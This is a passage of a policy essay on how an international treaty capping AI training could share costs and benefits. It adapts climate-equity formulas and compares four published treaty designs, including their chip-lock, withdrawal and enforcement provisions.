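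AI has done other kinds of harm. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports a joint statement in which two networks of campaigners from developing countries accuse the industry of exploiting the global South's workers, minerals, land, energy and water. Where these accusations are true, AI companies owe something to the workers and communities they have hurt. But they would owe it even if nobody feared a catastrophe, so we can't use that debt to decide who should pay for a cap on training.

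A better version of the argument is that past emissions, besides harming people, used up most of the carbon dioxide the world could safely emit, which left less room for countries that industrialized later. A training run doesn't use up anyone else's allowance in this way, but research has a similar effect, because each gain in training efficiency lowers the safe cap on training. Most of this research came from the countries now in the lead, so a state that starts later will have less room to train than they had. Latecomers' complaint about this seems fair to me, although the same research also gave them capable models they can download for free.

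### Whether risk or profit creates a debt

If AI's leaders have not yet caused the harm, they may still owe something for having risked it. Negligence law mostly requires actual damage before anyone owes compensation. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone may lose a license, but doesn't owe money to every pedestrian they passed. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, call this requirement one of the most fundamental in this area of law, but argue against it. Some philosophers are also sympathetic to the idea that people can owe something for imposing a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's theory that our practices of compensation reflect a deeper rule, which holds people liable for imposing a risk on others.

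The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people may impose a risk if they commit beforehand to compensating the victims in full. This works tolerably well for car accidents, but a global catastrophe might leave no survivors to compensate, or nobody able to pay them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil tries to address this problem with a proposal he discusses in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Courts would let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, so that the companies paid for the larger risk while courts could still make them pay. A treaty could copy the idea, but it would produce no money until something had gone badly wrong.

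States would also be unable to agree on a price for the risk. Häggström calculates that if a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A country of 40 million people could claim 40 of those deaths and, at an invented price of $1 million per life, demand $40 million. If the chance were 1 percent, it could demand $400 billion. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by at least as much as these two, which are a factor of 10,000 apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance that AI development leads to extinction, given what AI might do for us. Häggström thinks the actual risk is already well above 10 percent, while many researchers consider it negligible.

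Hayenhjelm raises a deeper objection to paying for risk in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*. She separates the wrong of exposing people to a danger from the wrong of harming some of them. Payment can make amends for either, but only if it expresses real regret, including an intention not to repeat the wrong. Otherwise, she writes, quoting the philosopher Peter Railton, compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". On this view, the leaders can't make amends for the risk until they stop training larger models, so a state that wants payment for the danger should also insist on equal restraint.

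Hayenhjelm accepts one other use of compensation, which is to even out a risk that falls more heavily on some people than on others, such as those who live beside a nuclear power station. The worst kind of AI catastrophe would threaten Americans about as much as Kenyans, but Kenyans get far less of the income from AI. That is a good reason to share the benefits, though it doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong.

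Profit alone is a weaker basis for a debt. As Caney describes it, the principle that beneficiaries should pay applies to people who gained from activities that emit greenhouse gases, and those activities hurt others. If a company sells a useful model and no catastrophe follows, it has not profited by harming anyone, at least as far as catastrophe is concerned.

### The Greenhouse Development Rights formula

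If negotiators still wanted the leaders' past conduct to count alongside their wealth, they could use the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which combines the two. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party, published the framework's second edition in 2008.

The calculation starts with people instead of countries. The framework takes a global poverty line of about $16 a day, adjusted for local prices, and adds a quarter to set a threshold of roughly $7,500 a year. A country's capacity, C, is all the income its people have above $7,500 each, as a share of the world total. Its responsibility, R, is its share of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out emissions from consumption below the threshold. The framework treats those as survival emissions, for which nobody should have to pay.

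A country's share of the bill is a weighted average of the two:

RCI = aR + bC, where a + b = 1

RCI stands for "responsibility and capacity indicator". The authors use equal weights, so a and b are both 0.5. A state with 20 percent of the world's capacity and 30 percent of its responsibility then owes

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 20% = 25%

of the cost. If the world has to raise $100 billion a year, this state pays $25 billion. Changing the weights can move its bill only between $20 billion and $30 billion, so the definitions of R and C usually matter more than the weights.

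Counting people individually makes a big difference to a country's measured capacity. In the paper's example, two countries each have a million people and an average income of $5,000. In one, everybody earns exactly $5,000, so the country's capacity is zero. In the other, 99 percent of the people earn $1,000 and 1 percent earn $401,000, which gives the country a capacity of $3.9 billion, so its rich can't use their neighbors' poverty as a reason not to contribute.

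The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework estimated that in 2010 the United States had 29.7 percent of the world's capacity and 36.4 percent of its responsibility, so it owed about 33 percent of the cost of climate action. China owed 5.5 percent and India 0.5 percent. China's share was projected to reach 15.2 percent by 2030. The formula would have raised that share as China grew richer and emitted more, so countries would not have had to negotiate over whether China was still a developing country.

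The climate regime could use these shares to divide either money or emission cuts. By 2030, the American share of the cuts would have exceeded the country's total emissions, so the United States would also have had to pay for cuts abroad. An AI agreement could use the shares to divide only money, since extra restraint in one country wouldn't make up for a dangerous training run in another.

The climate equity framework rests mainly on the practical argument that rich countries can't stabilize the climate without poor ones, and that poor ones won't help if doing so threatens their development. This argument is less convincing for AI as long as chip suppliers can restrain poorer states without their consent.

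### Putting AI into the formula

Negotiators could adapt the formula by leaving capacity as it is and replacing emissions with training compute or AI revenue. No one publishes complete national figures for either, so the table uses rough substitutes. For compute, it uses Epoch AI's estimates of where the computing power acquired since 2022 is located. For revenue, it uses visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, which the think tank RAND analyzed and Lean reports. Every row uses the framework's projections of capacity for 2020, about 26 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China.

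| Measure of responsibility | US responsibility | US share of the bill | Chinese responsibility | Chinese share of the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide since 1990 | 32% | 29% | 11% | 10% |
| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| Visits to chatbot websites | 93% | 60% | 6% | 8% |

The choice of measure can double what the United States owes but barely changes what China owes. The United States would therefore fight over which measure to use for as long as it could, and some of its objections would be good.

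Training compute is a poor measure of blame because equal amounts of it don't create equal danger. If companies were charged by compute, a careful company and a reckless one would owe the same for training runs of the same size. Latecomers would also owe less for equally dangerous models as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a company that waited three years would owe one twenty-seventh as much, even if its model went on to cause a catastrophe.

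It is also hard to assign AI development to a single country. An American company might train a model in the United Arab Emirates and sell it mostly to customers in India. Climate negotiators face the same problem with goods that one country makes and another consumes, but they at least know where the emissions were released. AI also has no obvious equivalent of survival emissions, because the same training run may produce a model that helps nurses in a poor district and writes advertisements in a rich one.

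Revenue has different faults as a measure of responsibility. A company that gives away the weights of a dangerous model may earn almost nothing from it, and an army's models earn nothing. Revenue also measures how much people valued a product, which is an odd basis for blame. Much of it becomes somebody's income, so the formula would count it once as responsibility and again as capacity.

A simpler formula would set a to zero and charge states only for their ability to pay. The state in the earlier example would then owe 20 percent. Caney records the usual complaint that this principle ignores who caused the problem. For AI, that complaint would come mostly from Europe. In the 2010 figures, the European Union had 28.8 percent of the world's capacity, almost as much as the United States, so it would have to pay nearly the same amount to end a race in which it was far behind.

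Computing power would, however, be a good basis for dividing one part of the bill, the cost of inspection. Inspectors would spend most of their time at the largest data centers, so the states that have them would cause most of that cost. Charging those states for it does not depend on a theory of historical guilt.

### Compensation for growth and for harm

The NPT pays nobody for the weapons they didn't build or the industries they didn't develop. The climate convention comes a little closer, because Article 4.8 requires governments to consider the needs of countries that climate policy itself may hurt, including those whose economies depend on fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia has pressed this point for decades and gained little. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn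 from drilling. By 2013 it had received around $13 million, so it gave up and prepared to drill.

Income lost by restraining AI is harder to estimate than the size of Ecuador's oil reserves. Suppose the state with 5,000 chips has an economy of $200 billion that grows by 3 percent a year under the agreement. If unrestricted AI would have added 0.1 percentage points to its growth, the agreement lowers its annual output by $2.6 billion after ten years. If AI would have added a full point, the loss is $27 billion a year. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and each government would choose the one that suited it. A rule that simply compensated losses would also send the largest payments to the United States, which probably has the most AI income to lose.

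The right to development in the climate framework is easier to defend because it rests on the principle that people below a decent standard of living shouldn't bear the cost of solving a common problem. It doesn't promise a country the money it might have made. An AI agreement could honor this right by exempting poor states from dues and paying for health and education programs that restraint would otherwise delay.

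Compensation for harm has a stronger basis than payment for risk, because someone has suffered. Mintz-Woo finds it plausible that some climate harms, possibly including those from historical emissions, create duties to compensate. The climate regime's loss and damage fund stops short of recognizing such a duty, but governments have had liability treaties for civilian reactors since the 1960s. These treaties make the operator liable for an accident regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance or an equivalent.

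An AI agreement could likewise make the developer liable for a disaster involving its model, so that victims wouldn't need to work out which company in the chain was to blame. But the reactor treaties let governments limit what operators owe, which protects victims of moderate accidents better than victims of enormous ones. The Soviet Union had joined none of these treaties by 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl. A developer liable for everything anyone did with its model would also stop giving the weights away, and poorer states would lose their best alternative to renting access.

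### A voice in decisions

People who face a danger have a better claim to be consulted about it than to be compensated for it, because being consulted doesn't require them to prove that anyone has harmed them or to agree on the probability that someone will. Häggström argues that AI companies lack collective consent from a well-informed public, given through democratic elections. He rejects the stricter requirement that they get everyone's informed consent, as a surgeon needs a patient's, because a single objector could then stop any large project. Between states, the nearest equivalent to collective consent is a vote.

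Developing countries already complain that they don't have a real say in AI governance. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the many recent high-level AI events have helped to marginalize many of their priorities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* says they bear heavy compliance burdens without real influence. It proposes that a state's duties depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and the strength of its institutions, an approach borrowed from the climate convention and from the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries. Because technological capacity would count, China would owe a great deal whether or not it classified itself as a developing country.

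The campaigners whose statement Lean reports also ask for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a global public computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use, and AI development that follows the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds relatively strong support for precaution in international law, but finds it unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only justifies them if they do. The principle may therefore not give states a legal right to demand that the leaders stop.

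The IAEA gives developing countries a limited voice because its board reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The climate conferences give every government enough say that a few can block what the rest want. Such blocking would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, whose members might have to lower the cap every year.

The Montreal Protocol has a more suitable rule. If its members can't reach consensus, they can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones, and the result binds all members. Under such a rule, the state with 5,000 chips would have no veto, but the leading states couldn't change the cap without the support of most states in its position.

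### Whether everyone has a claim to AI's benefits

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues more broadly that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits. The paper begins with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations, while women and babies died in difficult births elsewhere. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use it for free.

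Most people would say that the Chamberlens behaved badly by keeping their invention to themselves. A restraint agreement withholds a technology from everyone, including its inventors, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments apply to it differently.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue first that people have a human right to basic goods such as health care and education, and therefore to technology that is the only way, or the best feasible way, to provide them. They concede that AI isn't yet necessary for most of these purposes, and that the claim no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. If nobody may build a more capable model, people still have a right to health care, so a poor state could demand treatment by other means or an exception for a medical system.

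The argument from beneficence is that people who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Developing AI is expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. The argument assumes that AI does far more good than harm. When a model is too dangerous to build, the same reasoning favors withholding it.

Another argument is based on luck. Through no fault of its own, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a rich country. If technology can narrow such gaps, the argument goes, those who control it should use it to do so. Critics accept that the gaps are unfair but doubt that unfairness alone obliges anyone to act. Withholding a technology from everyone opens no new gap, although it leaves the old ones in place. So the argument still supports helping poor countries,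 but that help need not involve AI.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also describe a "global tree of knowledge". Developers built AI on centuries of shared science and still depend on teachers, miners and taxpayers all over the world, so they owe something in return. The reply to Nozick, who held that people who passively enjoy a public good don't have to pay for it, is that AI developers use public knowledge deliberately and on an industrial scale. Models prevented by a cap would produce no profits to share, but developers would still owe a debt for existing ones. This argument also doesn't require proof that developers harmed anyone, which makes it a better reason for charging the leaders in AI than historical responsibility.

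The last argument concerns the world economy. Its rules are coercive, poor countries can't realistically opt out of them, and some, such as lopsided trade rules, keep people poor. Those who gain from this system should therefore help to fix it, and advanced technology is a powerful means of doing so. This argument doesn't depend on AI, so a ban on larger models doesn't weaken it, but negotiators also can't use it to work out how much of the remedy belongs in an AI treaty.

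None of the five gives anyone a claim to the forbidden models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their thesis to technology that is likely to create enormous value, and they acknowledge that advanced AI might not qualify. Where knowledge is dual use, they accept restrictions on sharing it and suggest delivering the benefits through safer tools and services. But an agreement will rarely withhold AI from everyone. If the leading states keep running models that other states may not train, the arguments for sharing apply fully to those models.

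How the leaders share the returns from AI also affects whether the restraint will last. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a proposed Windfall Trust, which would use a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to benefit everyone alive. If an agreement paid poorer states a percentage like this instead of a fixed annual sum, their income would rise with the industry's, giving them a reason to vote for a higher cap.

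## What published AI agreements offer states that give something up

Governments have not drafted a treaty that gives states a share of AI's returns, and no state could count on a share without one. Researchers have published designs for such agreements, and four of them cover most of the range of what these designs offer states.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Members would regulate dangerous frontier models at home, share the benefits of safe ones, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states that don't join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would let a state import advanced chips in large numbers only if a new international AI agency found that the state met its safety standards. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu,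 Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses the name "NPT+" for a regime that stops advanced AI from spreading and sets norms for how its owners use it. Hatz adds that NPT+ includes some sharing of benefits. The remaining design is the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Design | What states give up | Whether the leaders stop | What other states receive | Who decides | What happens to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
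| Chips for Peace | Freedom to build or release dangerous models without common safety rules | No, but they follow the same rules | A choice of model access, computing, training or cash, in unstated amounts | Members negotiate the standards and apply them at home | No frontier chips or risky model weights, perhaps no large-scale cloud computing |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Untracked advanced chips and full control over their own AI safety rules | No | The right to buy advanced chips, and help with skills and computing | The agency sets standards, and chip-producing states enforce them | No large imports of advanced chips |
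| NPT+ | For most states, advanced AI of their own | No, but they accept norms of use | A share of the benefits | The states that enforce it | The leaders try to keep the technology from them |
| MIRI draft | Training above the cap, some research, and unmonitored chip clusters | Yes | The right to keep and buy monitored chips | The United States and China, each with a veto | No chips, and possibly sanctions, sabotage or air strikes |

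### Whether the leaders give anything up

Under Chips for Peace, developers would probably test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities, and members could release some models that have them, with safeguards. An American company could therefore keep training larger models as long as they met the standards. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their own national champions, and that a government developing frontier AI itself would be even harder to restrain.

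Belfield would restrict the leading states even less. The same paper proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project. Other countries would then track their chips and admit inspectors while the allies built the next generation of models. Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the chip agreement unfairly divides states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from states that are not. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and will continue anyway, so an agreement at least gives excluded states a way to regain access. That is a fair reason to prefer the agreement to the present policy, but it does little to show that the terms are just.

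There is a practical reason for letting the leading states continue. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the United States still had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Non-proliferation is the only multilateral approach for which they find a strong precedent, but they doubt it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons, and they conclude that it is too soon to choose an approach.

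The MIRI draft asks for the kind of restraint that Scher and colleagues can't find in the historical record. They do cite treaties that set limits below what the leading powers already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made Washington and Moscow each phase out more than four thousand warheads. But the navies kept large fleets and could build other kinds of ship, and both superpowers kept thousands of warheads. The MIRI draft resembles these cases a little, because the leading states could keep running their existing models, but they would give up the next generation without the reassurance of a substitute.

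The draft's rules bind the leaders, but the leaders would also control enforcement. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspicious site) on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the rules.

The two leading states would still watch each other. The draft lets both run independent verification with their own intelligence services, and its technical body must give them everything it learns. Other members have no such right. They can raise a concern, expect an explanation within five days, and ask the Council for help if it doesn't satisfy them. This may be enough while the two leading states distrust each other, but nobody else could stop them if they agreed to loosen the cap.

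The Council could also amend the treaty by its own agreement, whereas an NPT amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members and of all five nuclear-weapon states. Other governments may recommend changes, which the Council may ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. Each would have a representative in the division that defines forbidden research, but the Council can veto that division's decisions too. The Council can add members, and Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats, so a middle-income state would be among the last to get one.

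Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, and the Council could limit its annual output even though Taiwan wouldn't be a party to the agreement or have a vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the NPT, and accept inspections under a separate arrangement, which would be a large concession.

### What the other states would receive

O'Keefe proposes the most generous offer. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing reserved for running models, training for their people, and cash. The states that expect to gain most from frontier AI would have to pay for this. O'Keefe also wants recipients to take the lead when members write these commitments, because many people in the global South feel that the IAEA's aid has fallen short of what it promised.

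The offer has several motives, which call for different ways of dividing the benefits. One is to compensate members for the burden of safety rules, which would justify payments in proportion to that burden. O'Keefe also considers it a moral imperative to use AI's gains to raise incomes everywhere, and for that purpose most of the money should go to the poorest countries, whatever they give up. Finally, O'Keefe hopes an American-backed plan would draw governments away from Chinese development programs. A donor with that aim would spend most on the countries China is courting, much as politics already influences who receives the IAEA's help.

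The paper bases the duty to pay on future gains from AI rather than on past conduct or present wealth, but it names no sums and no formula. Climate negotiators have fought for decades over what that duty should be based on, and the paper's choice avoids a dispute over guilt. It also means that donors would owe little if AI proved less profitable than they hoped, even if recipients had followed the rules for years.

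Like the IAEA with nuclear technology, Belfield's agency would both promote AI and police it. To promote AI, it could offer training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public goods. Poorer states have reason to be cautious, because the IAEA's help averages well under €1 million per country a year. An AI agency with a similar budget could provide useful training but few chips.

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft commits money or model access to poorer members. This is odd, because Scher and colleagues modeled its preamble on the NPT's and quote the passage affirming that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Article IV of the NPT makes that principle a right. The MIRI preamble refers only to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, and no later article creates a right to them.

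Only Council members pay the regular budget, so a poor state would owe no dues, but it would have to update its register of chips every 90 days and set up a domestic agency to police research. Scher and colleagues describe the presumption in favor of chip sales between members as an incentive to join, but most countries can already buy chips, so joining would mainly keep them from losing that access. Article XIII lets a member use a model it didn't train only if the owner agrees.

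The nearest thing to benefit sharing is in an appendix, outside the treaty text, where Scher and colleagues sketch how governments might work up to a full agreement. One early step is to pool resources so that countries can benefit from AI without each paying for its own program. This step could easily become a treaty article in which the United States and China promise members a fixed amount of monitored computing each year. Supplying it would cost the two countries much less than the training they had given up.

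### The recipient that leaves with the chips

O'Keefe identifies a problem with generous sharing but leaves it for others to solve. A state could join, collect chips and model weights, then withdraw and keep them. Suppose suppliers gave the state with 5,000 chips another 10,000. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take it a little over six months instead of 19. If the agreement had the NPT's exit clause, the state could withdraw after three months' notice and finish the run well within a year of giving notice.

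Belfield's answer is that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. This is a good reason to think that a state that left would fall behind its competitors. It gives less reassurance that the state couldn't build dangerous AI, because old chips still do as many operations per second as when they were new. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, those chips become more useful over time for reaching any given level of capability.

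Under the MIRI draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either place its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the Council's control or destroy them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the exit terms they usually find in older treaties. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s cost about $156 million, and the draft provides no compensation, even for chips the state bought with its own money before it joined. A fairer clause would take back only the chips that came as benefits, and pay for the rest.

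A state that is leaving in anger may refuse to hand over anything. Scher and colleagues therefore mention some stronger methods that they left out of the draft:

- The United States and China could put switches in each other's clusters, so that either could shut the other's down for good.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license.
- Members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

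Belfield describes a similar lock, a small extra processor on the chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate. He also suggests building slow connections into exported chips, which would hinder training even if nobody could switch the chips off.

Much of this technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be available within months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

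The locks also create a new danger for the recipient, because whoever holds the key can shut down its hospitals' models during an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. The risk depends heavily on how many governments must approve a license. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing to renew during such a dispute. If the chips need all five approvals, the recipient has a 41 percent chance of losing them. If any three are enough, the chance is below 1 percent. Requiring only three approvals weakens enforcement very little. After a real violation, when each government might be 90 percent likely to refuse, the chips would still stop working 99 percent of the time. In practice allies tend to refuse together, so the recipient should insist on keyholders that don't all belong to one bloc.

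Nothing similar works for weights once a state can read them. A supplier might try to keep the weights encrypted inside secure chips in the recipient's own data center, but that relies on the same immature hardware.

### How the designs treat outsiders

An agreement can attract states by offering benefits to members or by penalizing non-members. All four designs are more specific about the penalties.

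Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose using trade pressure without a cap or a security treaty. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation and shipping bodies check whether governments enforce safety rules. Members could refuse to export specialized hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse imports from those jurisdictions that were produced with the help of AI, which would put pressure even on countries that never wanted advanced chips. As more companies use AI, these import restrictions would come to cover most of what a country sells abroad.

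The MIRI draft has the harshest terms. Suppliers would by default refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and Scher and colleagues add that members could also cut off outsiders' access to rented computing and models. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage or bomb its data centers. The draft treats this as a last resort and forbids occupation or regime change. Other members promise not to retaliate. The same rules apply to members and to states that have left. The Council reviews each attack but can condemn one only by unanimous vote, so the United States and China could each veto condemnation of its own strike.

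Scher and colleagues would answer that a deterrent has to be credible, and that one uncontrolled project could kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, a threat of force is easier to defend here than in most treaties. A government that doubts the danger will see a treaty that lets two powers bomb its data centers and offers it nothing new.

### Whether the state with 5,000 chips should sign

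The state would give up the least under Chips for Peace. Its developers mostly adapt other people's models, few of which would count as dangerous under the agreement's tests, and monitoring would concentrate on the largest users of computing. The state would also gain something from the listed benefits. It should sign, provided that the text specifies the amounts and donors face some consequence for failing to pay. Reserved computing would probably be worth more to it than cash, which can be hard to spend on computing when chips are scarce.

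The Secure Chips Agreement is less attractive, but refusing it could hurt the state more. Chips last only a few years, so if the state replaces a fifth of its stock each year, it needs 1,000 new ones annually to keep the stock the same size. If the agreement sets the limit for a "large quantity" well above 1,000, the state could stay out with little effect, but if the limit is below that, it has little choice but to join. Published standards would at least be more predictable than American export policy has been over the past two years, which would help anyone planning a data center. The state should sign, and use the negotiations to secure a guaranteed budget for the agency's promotional work.

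NPT+ would put the state in the same position it already has under the NPT. It would give up advanced AI while other states kept theirs, and the benefits it got in return would depend on those states' goodwill. Norms on how AI is used might protect it from some attacks. But non-nuclear states had little leverage after the NPT was made permanent in 1995, so the state should refuse a permanent agreement and ask for a fixed term, with renewal depending on what the leading AI states have delivered.

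The state would lose the most under the MIRI draft. Any training run that used all the state's chips for more than about an hour and a half would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body's director could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days, and the Council could then make the change permanent. In return, the leaders would accept the same cap from the same day, which none of the other designs offers.

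If the state's government believes that superintelligence could kill its citizens, it should want this treaty to exist. But a halt by the United States and China would make the state safer even if it didn't sign, so all it would gain by signing is continued chip sales and freedom from sanctions. Both countries would want it to sign, because its chips could exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. That gives it some bargaining power, though not much against two superpowers. It should ask for a guaranteed supply of computing, payment for any chips it must surrender, and a vote on changes to the cap. If they refuse all of this, it would probably still have to sign, but would have good reason to do only what the text required.

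### What governments have asked for and discussed

Developing countries have mostly asked for the means to use and build AI. They have said less about payment for restraint, understandably, since nobody has formally asked them to accept any. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali adopted a declaration that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. The fund would be an investment in AI rather than compensation for accepting a cap on training.

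The two leading powers, the United States and China, have each sponsored a UN resolution on sharing AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the American one, of 21 March 2024, on safe AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one, of 1 July 2024, on helping countries build their AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and governments can easily agree to share when no one has to pay a stated amount. In September 2024 UN members also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the power to limit what AI a country trains.

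China has continued to compete as a provider. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, presenting it as a way to help developing countries catch up. O'Keefe had warned a year earlier that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese aid that had fewer conditions. Such competition is good for recipients while it lasts, but it also makes it harder to persuade governments to accept restraint, because a government that dislikes the conditions can turn to the other supplier.

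France came closer to a specific transfer. Belfield reports that before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, its organizer, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. If the 1 percent applied to new chips, developing countries would get 10,000 of every million H100s sold, twice what the invented state owns. The summit produced a public-interest foundation, but governments did not commit to the 1 percent, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general declaration.

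So far, researchers and campaigners have proposed applying the climate principle to AI, for example in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* and in the southern networks' statement that Lean reported. A treaty would have to turn the principle into dates, sums and lists of countries, as the Montreal Protocol's drafters did. The four designs borrow little of it. Two differentiate who pays, with O'Keefe charging the states that gain most and the MIRI draft charging Council members, but neither gives poorer states a lighter version of the main restriction. Differentiating payments is probably the right part of the principle to copy, because a cap on training can tolerate few exceptions.

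Washington and Beijing have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose adding a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Neither measure would slow AI training or require anything of other countries.

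Britain announced the newest official plan on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Only beneficial use clearly leaves room for what poorer states want, and Britain could propose anything from a funded program to a statement of good intentions. Most governments will not take part in the G20 talks, though the African Union has had a seat since 2023 and could raise the Kigali fund there.
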